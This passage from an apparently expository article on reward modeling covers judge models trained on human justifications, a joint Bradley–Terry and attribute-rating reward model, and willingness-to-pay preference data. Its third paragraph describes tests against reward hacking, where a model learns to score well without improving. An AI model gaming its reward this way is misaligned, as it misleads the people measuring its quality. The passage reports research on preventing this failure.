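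People's comparisons contained information that their ratings lacked. The same may be true of judge models, but this experiment didn't test that. Training its judges to reproduce people's written justifications made them less accurate, which is a reason for caution about written feedback. But those judges learned from only about 6,600 tasks with loosely structured comments, and J1 and IRPM later got good results by rewarding correct verdicts instead of training judges to imitate explanations.

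### Training on both at once

More recently, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two kinds of label in one reward model. They gave a single language model two outputs, one trained on pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss and the other trained to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Training adds the two losses, so both affect the same internal representation of an answer.

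Experiments tested whether the joint model prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without getting better. The test prompts came from a different source than the training data, and a larger reward model served as the measure of true quality. Several existing methods failed in reinforcement learning, in picking the best of many answers, or in both. The joint model clearly beat them in both settings, even when only its Bradley–Terry output supplied the reward.

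Combining the scores of two separately trained models was less reliable. This approach was worse at picking the best of many answers than the Bradley–Terry model alone, because the ratings model had too little good data and made the combined scores less accurate. In joint training, the plentiful pairs improved the predicted ratings as well, and a 7B model trained this way outperformed a 70B baseline. These results are a practical reason to keep the original scores after turning them into pairs. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also argues that training needs the strength of a preference as well as its direction, but notes that people often find it hard to put a number on an answer's quality. It uses what they would be willing to pay instead.
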